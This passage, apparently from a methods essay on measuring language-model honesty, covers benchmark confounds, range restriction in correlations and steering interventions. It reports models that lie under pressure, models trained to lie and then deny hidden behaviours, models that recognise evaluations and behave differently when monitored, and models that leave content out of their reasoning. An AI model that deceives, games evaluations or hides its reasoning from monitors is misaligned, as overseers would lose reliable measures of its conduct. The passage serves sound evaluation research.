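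Namjoo and colleagues found that six surface features, chiefly the number of negations, were enough to classify 68.9% of TruthfulQA answers correctly. They then trained simple classifiers on language models' activations for TruthfulQA answers and tested them on 131 new questions in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and length typical of a true one. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time, well below chance. Training it on a subset of TruthfulQA with the surface differences mostly removed raised that to 45.0%. On questions written without this mismatch between style and truth, it scored just over 60% after either kind of training. The classifier had therefore learned stylistic cues from the original data, and these misled it when false answers were written in the style of true ones.

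Nobody ran these tests on Gemini, and both used the two-option version rather than MC1. But one result from the first version of Gemini fits the same account. A vector trained for one step on one question raised the TruthfulQA score by 10.5 points, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions, and by 1.0 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. One question cannot teach a model the facts behind hundreds of others, so the vector must have drawn on something the model could already do, perhaps distrusting popular beliefs or recognizing how the test's true answers are written. The Natural Questions result can't distinguish between these explanations, because that test was not built around popular misconceptions.

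The model could have learned the same patterns from the prompt or through LoRA, so their 95% is no purer a measure of truthfulness than the vector's 92.6%. Pro may have learned more from the prompt than the test's style, since putting TruthfulQA examples in front of questions from other tests raised its accuracy on MMLU and Natural Questions, although it lowered accuracy on the question-answering part of HaluEval.

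### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation is that the test measured something other than what the team wanted to change. This would explain why scores rose 17.6 points on multiple choice but did not rise in written answers. A stronger rival method does not explain that difference, though it probably explains why the project ended. The size of the rival's advantage is unknown as long as it is unclear which model produced each score. The order of the top scores could be due entirely to the test having too few questions. The mechanism did not fail on multiple choice, but it may have failed on written answers. It may also fail with very small training sets, since one example no longer produced a significant gain on the second version.

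Recording each method's answer to each question, on one model and one set of test questions, would have settled the ranking. Results for Flash and Pro on both versions, using prompts with many examples, would have shown how much prompting improved. The team could have tested what the vector encoded by training a second one with the questions hidden. If the second vector had also raised the score by 15 points, most of the original effect would have come from patterns in the answers.

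The team could also have combined the vector with a shorter prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed an S-shaped curve as the prompt gained examples, and that steering shifted the curve. With 256 examples, Gemini was already near the top of the curve, where a shift is hard to detect. A prompt with 8 or 16 examples might have left room to see whether the vector added anything to them and how many it could replace.

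## Reading correlations when the models are too much alike

The Gemini team compared a model with a steered copy of itself. Other claims about honesty involve patterns across many models, for example that more capable models lie more, or that an intervention helps the least honest models most. The usual evidence is a correlation, which depends heavily on which models the researcher includes. If the models are too similar, a real relationship can almost disappear and a false one can appear in its place.

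### How a narrow sample weakens a correlation

Suppose capability and honesty have a correlation of 0.60 across a wide range of models. If we measure both on scales with a standard deviation of 1, a model that is 1 unit more capable is on average 0.6 units more honest. Capability accounts for 0.36 of the variance in honesty, and everything else for 0.64.

Suppose the study included only models of middling capability, halving the standard deviation of capability. The slope would still be 0.6, but the variance due to capability would fall from 0.36 to 0.09, while everything else would still contribute 0.64. Capability's share of the variance would drop from 36% to 12%, and the correlation, which is the square root of that share, would drop from 0.60 to 0.35.

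The general formula is known as Thorndike's Case 2, after the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

*r* = *uR* / √(1 − *R*² + *u*²*R*²)

Here *R* is the correlation in the wide sample, *r* is the correlation in the narrow one, and *u* is the narrow sample's spread divided by the wide sample's. To go the other way, let *U* = 1/*u*:

*R* = *Ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *U*²*r*²)

With *r* = 0.35 and *U* = 2, this gives back 0.60.

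The second formula corrects the estimate but adds no information. With 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.35 runs from about −0.28 to 0.77. Correcting both ends gives −0.50 to 0.92, so the relationship could still be positive or negative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, a study needs about 62 models if the correlation is 0.35 and about 20 if it is 0.60.

### Honesty and capability across models

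The best-known result of this kind is the rank correlation of −0.60 between training compute and honesty on MASK, which Ren and colleagues calculated from 27 models in the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Models from one developer share data and methods, so these 27 provide less independent evidence than 27 unrelated models would.

The correlation also depends on the scoring. Items on which a model has no belief favour small models, and the correlation weakened when the researchers left them out. It also weakened when they counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. With both changes, they found no correlation.

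The choice of models matters at least as much. The paper lists scores for 32 models, so readers can calculate the correlation between honesty (MASK's headline score) and factual accuracy in different parts of the range.

| Models | Number | Spread of accuracy | Correlation with honesty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 17.8 points | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.47 |
| Accuracy below 70% | 19 | 15.5 points | −0.88 | −0.95 to −0.71 |
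| Accuracy above 70% | 13 | 3.8 points | +0.37 | −0.23 to +0.76 |

Among the 13 most accurate models, those with higher accuracy tended to lie less. But this correlation falls to almost exactly zero without the two Claude models, which had the highest accuracy and two of the three lowest lying rates in the group. A researcher who tested only these 13 models might report that knowledgeable models are more honest, although the correlation may reflect how one company trains its models.

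Range restriction alone could explain much of the difference between the full sample and the top group. If the overall relationship held throughout, the first formula would give a correlation of −0.20 among the top 13 models, which is just inside the interval. The relationship itself may also change once models have enough knowledge to hold stable beliefs, but 13 models are too few to tell whether it does.

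*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had earlier examined whether tests of AI safety simply track general capability. It combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on the MC1 form of TruthfulQA was 0.81. For the models with known or estimated training compute, the correlation with compute was 0.83. Resistance to sycophancy was negatively correlated with capability, at −0.67.

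These models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on recent ones. The result is still good evidence that TruthfulQA measured much the same thing as capability tests did, since those tests correlated with one another at only about 0.68 on average. But the sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. If the models had covered only 30% of that spread in capability, the same relationship would have given a correlation of about 0.39.

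*Safetywashing* treats correlations below 0.40 as low and recommends that new safety tests report their correlation with capability. A developer who followed this advice using only leading models could conclude that a test was independent of capability when a wider sample would show that the two are correlated.

### Honesty and behaviour in a game

If MASK measures a general tendency to deceive, models with low scores might be better at games that reward deception. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of the game Among Us built in Minecraft. Two of the eight players are impostors, who try to kill the others without getting caught and deflect suspicion at meetings. Twelve models that can process images each played 96 matches as the impostors, and the researchers also ran the public MASK items on all twelve.

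The correlation between honesty and the impostors' win rate was −0.16 (p = 0.61). The negative sign fits the hypothesis, but the 95% interval is about −0.67 to 0.45, so the result is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemma4-26B-A4B had similar honesty scores, 58 and 55, but won 66.7% and 36.5% of their matches.

The researchers also analysed all 1,152 matches individually. Each additional 10 points of honesty multiplied the odds of an impostor win by 0.92 (interval 0.80 to 1.06). They describe this analysis as more powerful, but more matches do not add models, and each model has only one honesty value. An analysis that treats the matches as independent therefore gives too narrow an interval.

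Win rates varied widely, from 36.5% to 70.8%, so range restriction isn't the obvious explanation here. A more likely problem is that winning takes more than a willingness to deceive. Models that won often as impostors also won often on the other side, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two win rates. When Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini more time to reason in one version of the setup, its win rate as an impostor fell from 58% to 21%, largely because it kept waiting for a moment without witnesses. Ahn and colleagues call the comparison with MASK exploratory and do not claim that MASK predicts success in the game.

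### A reliable test can fail to separate similar models

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between test-takers. The rest is measurement error. Reliability can therefore change with who takes the test, even if the questions and the size of the errors stay the same.

On a 500-item test, a model that scores around 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's reliability is 0.96. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, reliability falls to 0.49, and about half of the variation between the models' scores is noise. A reliability of 0.96 from a broad leaderboard therefore doesn't show how well the test ranks a few similar models. The standard error is more useful to report because it applies to any sample of models that score around 70%.

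Models with the closest scores are the most likely to change places between two rankings. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well AI predicts the effects of changes at companies, compared rankings of 12 models on its benchmark and on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, but one model ranked second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had nearly equal scores. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. *STRABLE* (2026), which tests machine learning on data tables, shows mathematically that as two benchmarks grow, how quickly their rankings come to agree depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

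Combining several tests can help distinguish models, but it helps less when scores are near the ceiling. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models that each answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by one answer. Chance alone would often produce a gap of four. Averaging in other tests makes the comparison depend less on that one answer, but close comparisons still require tests that separate the leading models.

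Item response models offer some help. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that its ability estimates continue to separate models whose safety scores exceed 0.95. But a difference between two estimates may not be real, so a researcher should check that the models rank in the same order on new items. The estimated item difficulties may also be wrong for the strongest models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and warns that larger models could change which items count as hard.

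### Why less honest models seem to gain more

To find out whether an intervention helps dishonest models most, a researcher might plot each model's gain against its baseline score. This plot tends to slope downward even if the intervention does nothing, because of regression to the mean. A model whose baseline score is low by chance will probably score higher on the next run, which looks like a gain, while one whose baseline score is high by chance will probably score lower.

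The false correlation arises because the gain is the second score minus the baseline, so any error in the baseline enters both axes of the plot with opposite signs. If the true gain is the same for every model and the errors in the two runs are independent and equally large, the expected correlation is:

correlation = −√((1 − reliability) / 2)

The false correlation between baseline score and gain is only −0.14 for the varied models above, where reliability is 0.96, but −0.51 for the similar models, where reliability is 0.49. Narrowing the sample therefore strengthens this false correlation, even though it weakens real ones. A team that tests an intervention on a dozen similar models could easily report that the least honest ones benefit most, when it has mainly measured noise.

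A separate baseline run solves this problem, as it does when researchers sort items by difficulty. The researcher uses one baseline run to place each model on the horizontal axis and the other to calculate its gain, so the same error doesn't appear on both axes. The remaining noise can make a real relationship harder to detect, but it does not create a false one. Treating the second baseline run as if it were an intervention also shows how steep the false slope would have been.

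If only one baseline run exists, plotting the gain against the average of the baseline and post-intervention scores removes the false slope, provided the errors are equally large in both runs. Neither method removes the downward slope that a ceiling can create. With enough language models, the researcher can fit a statistical model to the individual passes and failures and estimate how true baselines relate to true shifts in log-odds.

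Ren and colleagues' results show how little a few models can settle, because which of two models improved more depended entirely on the method. Llama-2-7B started with a MASK score of 78.5% and Llama-2-13B with 75.3%. The honesty prompt helped the slightly more honest 7B model more. LoRRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights to bring its activations closer to those produced by an honesty prompt, helped the 13B model more, by 13.1 points compared with 6.6 for the 7B model.

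### When a correction makes things worse

Thorndike's formula assumes the relationship is a straight line, with equal scatter around it everywhere. A ceiling breaks both assumptions, because the line flattens and the scatter shrinks near the top of the test. If the line is completely flat among the leading models, their correlation is zero, and the formula leaves it at zero.

The MASK scores show that a correction for range restriction can fail badly when the relationship is not linear or the sample is small. Among the 13 most accurate models, the correlation between accuracy and honesty was +0.37. The spread in accuracy is 4.7 times as large in the full set, so the correction formula estimates a correlation of +0.88 there, but the actual correlation is −0.70.

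The formula also requires the spread in the wider population, and personnel researchers have long disputed how to estimate it. Employers want to know how well a test predicts job performance among applicants, but they can observe performance only among the people they hired. If they hired those with the highest test scores, the correlation among employees will be lower than it would be among applicants. Most studies do not report the spread among applicants, so researchers who combined many studies estimated it from the few that did and applied the same correction to every study.

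In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that overcorrecting for range restriction had substantially inflated the field's main results. Most of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had hired by some other method. Even if that method had a correlation of 0.5 with the test, the spread of test scores among employees would usually be at least 90% of the spread among applicants. One European analysis covered 120 studies of cognitive ability tests, 78% of which had used current employees, but it corrected every study as if the spread among applicants were 1.61 times the spread among the people tested. Together with a correction for unreliable performance ratings, this raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

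Guessing the applicants' spread from how selective an employer is can also go wrong. Sackett and colleagues cite data on SAT scores from 174 colleges, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had chosen students on SAT scores alone, the applicants' spread would have been 1.54 times that of the enrolled students, but it was only 1.2 times.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues recommended leaving a correlation uncorrected when there is no trustworthy figure for the unrestricted spread of scores. Critics objected that missing data do not show that there was no restriction, and that national figures could be adjusted downward and used instead. They added that restriction varies between kinds of test and tends to be larger for cognitive ability. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues supported correction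 when the necessary data are available. They accepted that severe restriction can occur among existing employees but considered it uncommon. The two sides mainly disagree about how much restriction there was in studies that never measured it.

This problem is harder for honesty researchers because language models have no equivalent of an applicant pool. The spread of scores across "all models" depends on how many small or old models researchers count. Researchers also rarely select models for their honesty scores. They usually choose recent, capable models, which narrows the range of honesty only to the extent that honesty and capability are related.

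Suppose the correlation between capability and honesty is −0.60, and a researcher's choice of models halves the spread of capability. The spread of honesty then falls by only 15%. If honesty correlates at 0.35 with another behaviour in this sample, correcting for the reduced spread of honesty gives about 0.40. A researcher who mistakenly used the halved spread of capability would report 0.60. The 0.40 is approximate, since a full correction also requires the correlation between capability and the other behaviour.

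### Adding models or applying a correction

Adding varied models is usually better than relying on an assumption about the wider range, because it supplies data. But the added models should differ mainly in the trait under study. Very small models widen the range of MASK scores, but largely because they often lack the beliefs being tested, so they can create a correlation that has little to do with honesty in larger models. Models of similar ability from different developers, or versions of one model trained to be more or less honest, would be more informative. The researcher should plot every model and check whether the pattern also holds within each family and without the most extreme models.

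Correcting a correlation for range restriction is reasonable when the researcher selected models directly on the variable on the horizontal axis, has scores from a clearly defined wider set of models on the same test with the same grader, and finds a roughly linear relationship with scores well below the ceiling. The researcher should then report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, with an interval for each, and the slope. Under the same assumptions, narrowing the range does not change the slope but makes it harder to estimate. If any of these conditions fails, it is safer to report only the uncorrected correlation, state the range of scores it covers, and limit the claim to models within that range.

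## Choosing models and situations where dishonesty is common enough to reduce

Even a varied set of models is little use in an honesty trial if none of them lies, and the most serious lies are hard to find in ordinary use. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company saw the most concerning misbehaviour only in stress tests. Researchers can create room for improvement in three ways, and a gain in honesty means something different in each. They can pressure an ordinary preference-tuned model to lie, train a model to lie, or find a model whose developers have already trained it to state falsehoods on some subject.

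### Ordinary models under pressure

MASK gives an ordinary model a reason to lie, and several teams have used it to test interventions on tuned models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the largest gain. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 53.6% to 75.5% with one method and to 81.2% with another. Both methods draw a boundary between the activations typical of honest and dishonest replies. As the model reads and writes, they shift the activations only of tokens (words or parts of words) that fall on the dishonest side. The first method reflects these activations across the boundary, so those that start further away move further. The second moves them all to a fixed point on the honest side. Steering also raised the score of a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

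An earlier study, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tested seven smaller models and varied how the steering was spread across layers. At layer ℓ the strength is

exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the layer that gets the most steering and σ sets how widely it spreads. All seven models scored higher with this schedule than without steering. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. Steering a single layer was less dependable:

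| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |

A researcher who tried only single-layer steering on the two Qwen models would have reported that steering fails on tuned models. If the scores come from MASK's 1,000 public items, the difference between two separate runs has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The two drops of about 2.5 points could be due to chance, but the gains of nearly 7 points probably are not. The team chose its settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores for the whole test, which may inflate the gains a little.

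These baselines are close to the share of honest answers that Ren and colleagues found in larger Llama models, and far below the share of answers that were not lies. The scores therefore probably don't count evasive answers as honest, so a model could not have raised them just by evading the question. Ren and colleagues' own interventions also raised the scores of two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.

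The Llama and Qwen models in these studies were all preference-tuned, so the results count against any general claim that honesty interventions fail on tuned models. They don't show that the interventions work as well after tuning as before, because none of these comparisons includes the same model before tuning.

### Honesty or disobedience

Pressure prompts often work by telling the model to mislead someone, so an intervention can raise the honesty score by making the model less obedient. In an extreme case, *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) tells five models to lie in answer to 1,012 general-knowledge questions. As the title suggests, such a test measures resistance to harmful instructions.

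The 2026 steering paper has its own test that helps separate honesty from disobedience. Each of its 112 scenarios gives the model a role and an earlier failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. The two versions of each prompt differ only in the closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. A judge model rated honesty at 93 out of 100 under the first instruction and 24 under the second, so the instruction to deflect created 69 points of headroom.

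Under the instruction to deflect, steering raised the score from 24 to as much as 77. Evasion can't explain all of that increase, because non-committal answers score below 60 on the judge's scale. The methods' best scores, between 62 and 77, came from steering the model's processing of the prompt as well as its reply. Steering the reply alone produced scores between 38 and 42. Part of the effect may therefore come from weakening the instruction to deflect before the model starts to answer.

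That would still help someone defend a model against malicious instructions, but it would be weaker evidence that the model had become more honest. A simple control is to give the steered model a harmless instruction, such as to answer in the form of a letter. If the model ignores that too, the vector probably reduces obedience in general.

Steering can also damage the model. The method that reached 81.2% on MASK lowered Llama's performance on general tests of ability, while the reflecting method, which reached 75.5%, preserved ability best. The paper also tested both methods in a text version of the game Among Us, where steering the two impostors toward honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with the first method and to 20% with the reflecting method. Becoming worse at the game could also lower the impostors' win rate, so these drops may not be due to honesty alone.

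### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested, which would inflate its honesty score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended).

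To see what this could do to an honesty score, suppose a model recognises 96% of a test's items and is honest on 99% of those, but on only 70% of the rest. Its score is

0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 70% = 97.8%

An intervention that raised honesty on the unrecognised items from 70% to 90% would raise the overall score by only 0.8 points, or four items out of 500. The model lies or evades in 30% of the situations it takes to be real, which are the ones that matter to users, but the small gain would look like a ceiling effect in a model that hardly ever lies.

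A model that is honest 97.8% of the time everywhere would get the same score as one that is more honest when it suspects a test, and AISI's figure doesn't distinguish between them. A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, and can believe it and still behave as usual. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored. This makes inflated honesty scores more plausible but doesn't measure the inflation. The 96% also comes from AISI's own test, and the rate on MASK could be quite different.

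Suspecting that a scenario is fictional might even lower a model's honesty score, because the model may see no harm in writing a false press release for it. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to assert falsehoods when it judged the harm to be low.

The obvious check is to compare honesty in transcripts where the model mentions a test with honesty in those where it doesn't. If the model mentions a test in 96% of transcripts, a 500-item test leaves only 20 where it doesn't. If the model were honest in 18 of those 20, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Those 20 scenarios also probably differ from the others in ways besides realism.

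The written reasoning may also be incomplete. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student around 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. Such a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

A better check is to write each scenario in several versions, with the same facts and pressure but different degrees of realism. If honesty falls as the scenarios become harder to distinguish from real use, the model's recognition of the test is inflating its score. If honesty stays level, the researcher still needs to know whether the model recognized the realistic versions as tests. A March 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* makes a similar measurement for automated audits of coding models, using a "realism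 win rate" that records how hard the audit transcripts are to tell from real use.

### Models trained to lie

Test recognition is less of a problem with a model that researchers have trained to lie, because they can confirm beforehand that it lies on the test even if it suspects it is being tested. Such training can also make the model lie often enough for a trial to measure a reduction.

The main study of honesty interventions on such models appeared on Anthropic's blog in November 2025. It covers 32 dishonest models, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a research newsletter. The best intervention was fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, using data unrelated to the tests. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary on the teaching site DAIR.AI Academy, reports that this raised honesty from 27% to 65%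 across five settings, which means it removed about half of the dishonesty.

Steering reduced dishonesty much less in Anthropic's study, by 15% according to the 2026 steering paper, which reports a 60% reduction for its own best method on MASK. The paper attributes much of the gap to better examples for computing the vector and to a search for the best layer. Both explanations are plausible, but a fair comparison would test both vectors in the same models on the same items. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the team's forum summary, explains that the team built several sets of examples before choosing a direction. If they chose between those sets by their MASK scores, the 60% figure is somewhat inflated.

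Fine-tuning for honesty requires training prompts, as well as test prompts, that the model sometimes answers dishonestly. If the model already answers every training prompt honestly, it can learn little about honesty from them. Researchers then can't tell from a flat test score whether the test has a ceiling effect or whether better-chosen training data would improve the model's honesty.

A bigger doubt is whether we can learn anything about ordinary models by repairing a fault that researchers have just created. As Casademunt and colleagues point out, an implanted behaviour can occupy a narrow part of the model and be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the technique under test. Recently trained behaviour may also be easier to undo than behaviour that developed over months of commercial training.

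The 2026 steering paper applied the same vector to an ordinary model and a damaged one, which is a rare direct comparison. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering then raised it to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with the other, compared with 81.2% and 75.5% for the ordinary model. The damaged model gained more because it started lower, but both models ended with almost the same scores. The damaged model's final scores were therefore a good guide to the ordinary model's, though we know this only because both were tested. The fine-tuning did not target honesty, so a model trained to defend one particular lie might respond differently.

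### Checking what a trained liar believes

A model trained to say false things is lying only if it still believes they are false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe this, or may have learned to repeat the sentence without treating it as a claim about the world. Smith and Chughtai (2025) had raised the more general problem that tests of deception need clear examples of models being deceptive, which are hard to get.

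*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, AISI, 2026) examined how often existing trained models pass this test. The forum version reports that the team surveyed seven families of these models and, in most, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The models' developers had usually checked that the models made the false statements, but not that they consistently believed otherwise. Most had built them for auditing research, where a consistent belief matters less.

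In an October 2025 study on Anthropic's blog, fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true sometimes implanted genuine belief in those facts, but not always.

Training that changes a model's beliefs can lower the effective ceiling in an intervention trial. Suppose training makes a model give false answers to 73 of 100 questions, and the model now sincerely believes 30 of those answers. A perfect honesty intervention would correct the other 43 and raise the share of true answers from 27% to 70%. A result of 65% would be close to the best possible, but a reader who assumed a ceiling of 100% would think the intervention had left about half of the lies in place.

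The 27% and 65% come from Anthropic's study, but the 30 sincere errors are invented. The study offers some evidence that its models still knew the truth. When researchers asked the models separately to classify their own statements, the models ranked a lie as more suspect than an honest statement 82% to 88% of the time. A model that fully believed its false statements could not do that. A minority of the false statements could still come from changed beliefs or reflexes, which would affect the ceiling.

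If a model's dishonesty is a reflex, a test can overstate the effect of an honesty intervention. Almost any further training might disrupt the reflex and raise the score without making the model more willing to report its beliefs. The natural control is to train a copy of the model on the same amount of ordinary chat data and measure how much its score rises.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that meet a stricter standard, using Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each has a hidden behaviour, such as dodging questions whose answers could increase animal suffering. Each model discusses the behaviour openly in its written reasoning, then denies it when a user asks. The belief and the lie appear in the same transcript, so researchers don't have to infer the belief from the training data. The team left out one variant because it did not lie consistently enough.

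The 13 models were made for testing lie detectors, but they would suit an intervention trial just as well. They are unusual liars, though, because they spell out their lies in their reasoning, which a model with something to hide need not do. The method also depends on the reasoning being a fair record of what the model believes. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Checking beliefs with neutral questions, as MASK does, avoids relying on the reasoning, but it fails if the model learned in training to give the false answer to those questions too.

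### Models that developers trained to censor

Chinese models that censor political subjects are already dishonest, so researchers don't have to train them to be. Even large models score low enough on the 90 test questions from Casademunt and colleagues to leave plenty of room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all had baseline honesty scores below 30 out of 100, and both methods the team tried on them raised the scores substantially.

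Putting sample answers in the prompt, changing the prompt's format, and fine-tuning on general honesty data helped most reliably on the smaller Qwen3 models. The benefit from fine-tuning and from honesty prompts differed a good deal between the two models. No method removed all the false statements.

There is better evidence that these models know the truth than there is for most models trained to lie. None of the methods used data about the censored subjects, so the facts they brought out must have been in the models already. When asked to judge their own answers as if another model had written them, the models did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which is uncensored. GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the reference facts, and the researchers scored its answers too, so the test's upper bound is measured rather than assumed.

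It is less clear that the successful methods made the models more honest. Sample answers helped even when they came from random conversations unrelated to truthfulness. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies, also raised honesty, although honesty data raised it more. Training on the same chat questions with replies written by a DeepSeek model lowered it. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of their best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, the forum report in which true and false training labels had the same effect, used the same testbed and also casts doubt on whether such methods increase honesty.

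The choice of questions also affects which method wins. The team preferred questions that the models answered falsely on some attempts and truthfully on others. Questions that the models always refuse would have given much lower baselines, leaving plenty of room for improvement, but they would have tested little about lying. The team expected that a method for removing refusals would easily win on such questions.

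The honesty score rewards completeness as well as accuracy, so methods that produce longer answers have an advantage. One of the most successful prompt formats produced notably longer text than the similar formats it was compared with, which helps explain why it revealed so many facts. Researchers could compare answers of equal length, or report the rate of contradicted facts separately, as this team did.

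### Matching the model to the claim

To find out whether an intervention makes ordinary tuned models more honest, researchers have to test it on those models. Censored models and models trained to lie are most useful when tested alongside them, because comparing results across all three kinds can narrow down what the intervention does.

Suppose a steering vector works on a model that was trained to lie and whose beliefs researchers have verified, but has no effect on an ordinary model that lies on 40% of the items. Since the vector works on the first model and the second has room to improve, neither a faulty procedure nor a ceiling effect is a good explanation. The vector may only undo recent training. If it instead works on the ordinary model under pressure but not on a censored model, it may be weakening instructions in the prompt, which would not correct falsehoods that training has built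 into the weights. Either result would be more informative than a null result on one model with a score of 96%.

Before the main trial, researchers can run each candidate model on a small separate sample and count the lies where they have evidence that the model believed otherwise. At a lying rate of 5%, a 500-item test contains about 25 lies, so an intervention that removed a third of them would change about eight answers. At 40%, it would change about 67. In August 2026, Anthropic published datasets of lies that ordinary open models had told in 12 settings. The datasets were collected to test lie detectors, but researchers can also use them to look for ordinary models that still lie often enough.

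## Writing and selecting items with room at the top

When a model lies on only 5% of a test's items, researchers can write harder items instead of looking for a less honest model. An honesty item is hard when the model has learned the answer but lying would serve another goal, such as making a sale or staying consistent with what it said earlier. Asking about an obscure fact does not make an item harder in this sense. If a model hasn't learned how many people lived in a small town in 1850, a wrong answer shows ignorance, and no honesty intervention should be expected to correct it.

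### Raising the pressure without changing the belief

Suppose a model answers customers' questions for a battery company, and its prompt includes a report that 9 of 50 batteries overheated in a test. A customer asks whether any overheated. Researchers can make the honest answer harder to give in at least four ways, but each may change something besides the pressure to answer dishonestly.

| Lever | Easier version | Harder version | What else may change |
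|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The sale is worth $100 | The sale is worth $100,000 | The scenario may look staged |
| Instructions | Answer the customer's questions | Don't let safety worries cost us the sale | The item may measure obedience |
| Earlier commitment | The model has not discussed safety | The model has already told the customer that none overheated | The model may treat its own claim as evidence |
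| Length of task | The question comes first | The question comes after 30 routine messages | The model may lose track of the report |

Some experimental evidence supports using stakes. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option, and varied how much the user would lose by being honest. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When models had to answer without reasoning first, they favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases, and the probability of honesty tended to fall as the loss grew. But the models were choosing what someone should do, not stating facts they knew, so stakes may work differently on an item like MASK's. The models were also more honest when they reasoned before answering, so a trial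 should allow the same amount of reasoning with and without the intervention.

Test items that put models under competitive pressure can leave a lot of room for improvement even when the prompt asks for honesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes models acting as merchants under pressure to win. The models made false claims in 82% to 99% of cases without an honesty instruction, and in 43% to 93% with one, across six wordings. Only a warning about a penalty to the merchant's reputation helped much, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A ceiling can't explain why the other wordings failed. The warning may have worked by raising the stakes of lying, which doesn't necessarily make a model more honest.

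MASK already varies earlier commitments. Its "doubling down" items extend its "known facts" items by testing whether a model stands by a falsehood it has told, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* explains. There is less evidence about conversation length. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on sycophancy and other behaviours, class a set of five-turn conversations as harder than sets with one or two turns, but the longer conversations also use more varied arguments.

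Researchers can check that the model's belief survives the added pressure by copying each version of the conversation, removing the stakes and the instruction to protect the sale, and asking how many batteries overheated according to the report. They should keep the item only if the model reliably answers nine. Asking in a fresh conversation, as MASK does for known facts, would miss a model that loses track of the report after 30 messages. If the model answers wrongly only when the copy contains its own earlier claim, the item is ambiguous, because the model may believe the claim or still be defending it.

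A confession is weaker evidence of what the model believed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that many models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, later admitted to dishonesty when asked. This suggests that they knew the truth, but a question about lying may also lead a model to confess falsely.

### Why items passed half the time are the most informative

In the Rasch model, the item response model in which only difficulty varies between items, a small rise δ in a model's honesty raises an item's pass rate *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. The random variance of a single pass or fail is also *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the rise and dividing by the variance leaves *p*(1 − *p*)δ², so an item's contribution to the estimate of honesty is:

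information = *p*(1 − *p*)

The standard error of the estimate, in log-odds, is one divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how many items a test needs for a standard error of 0.2 if the model attempts each item once.

| Pass rate | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 859 |

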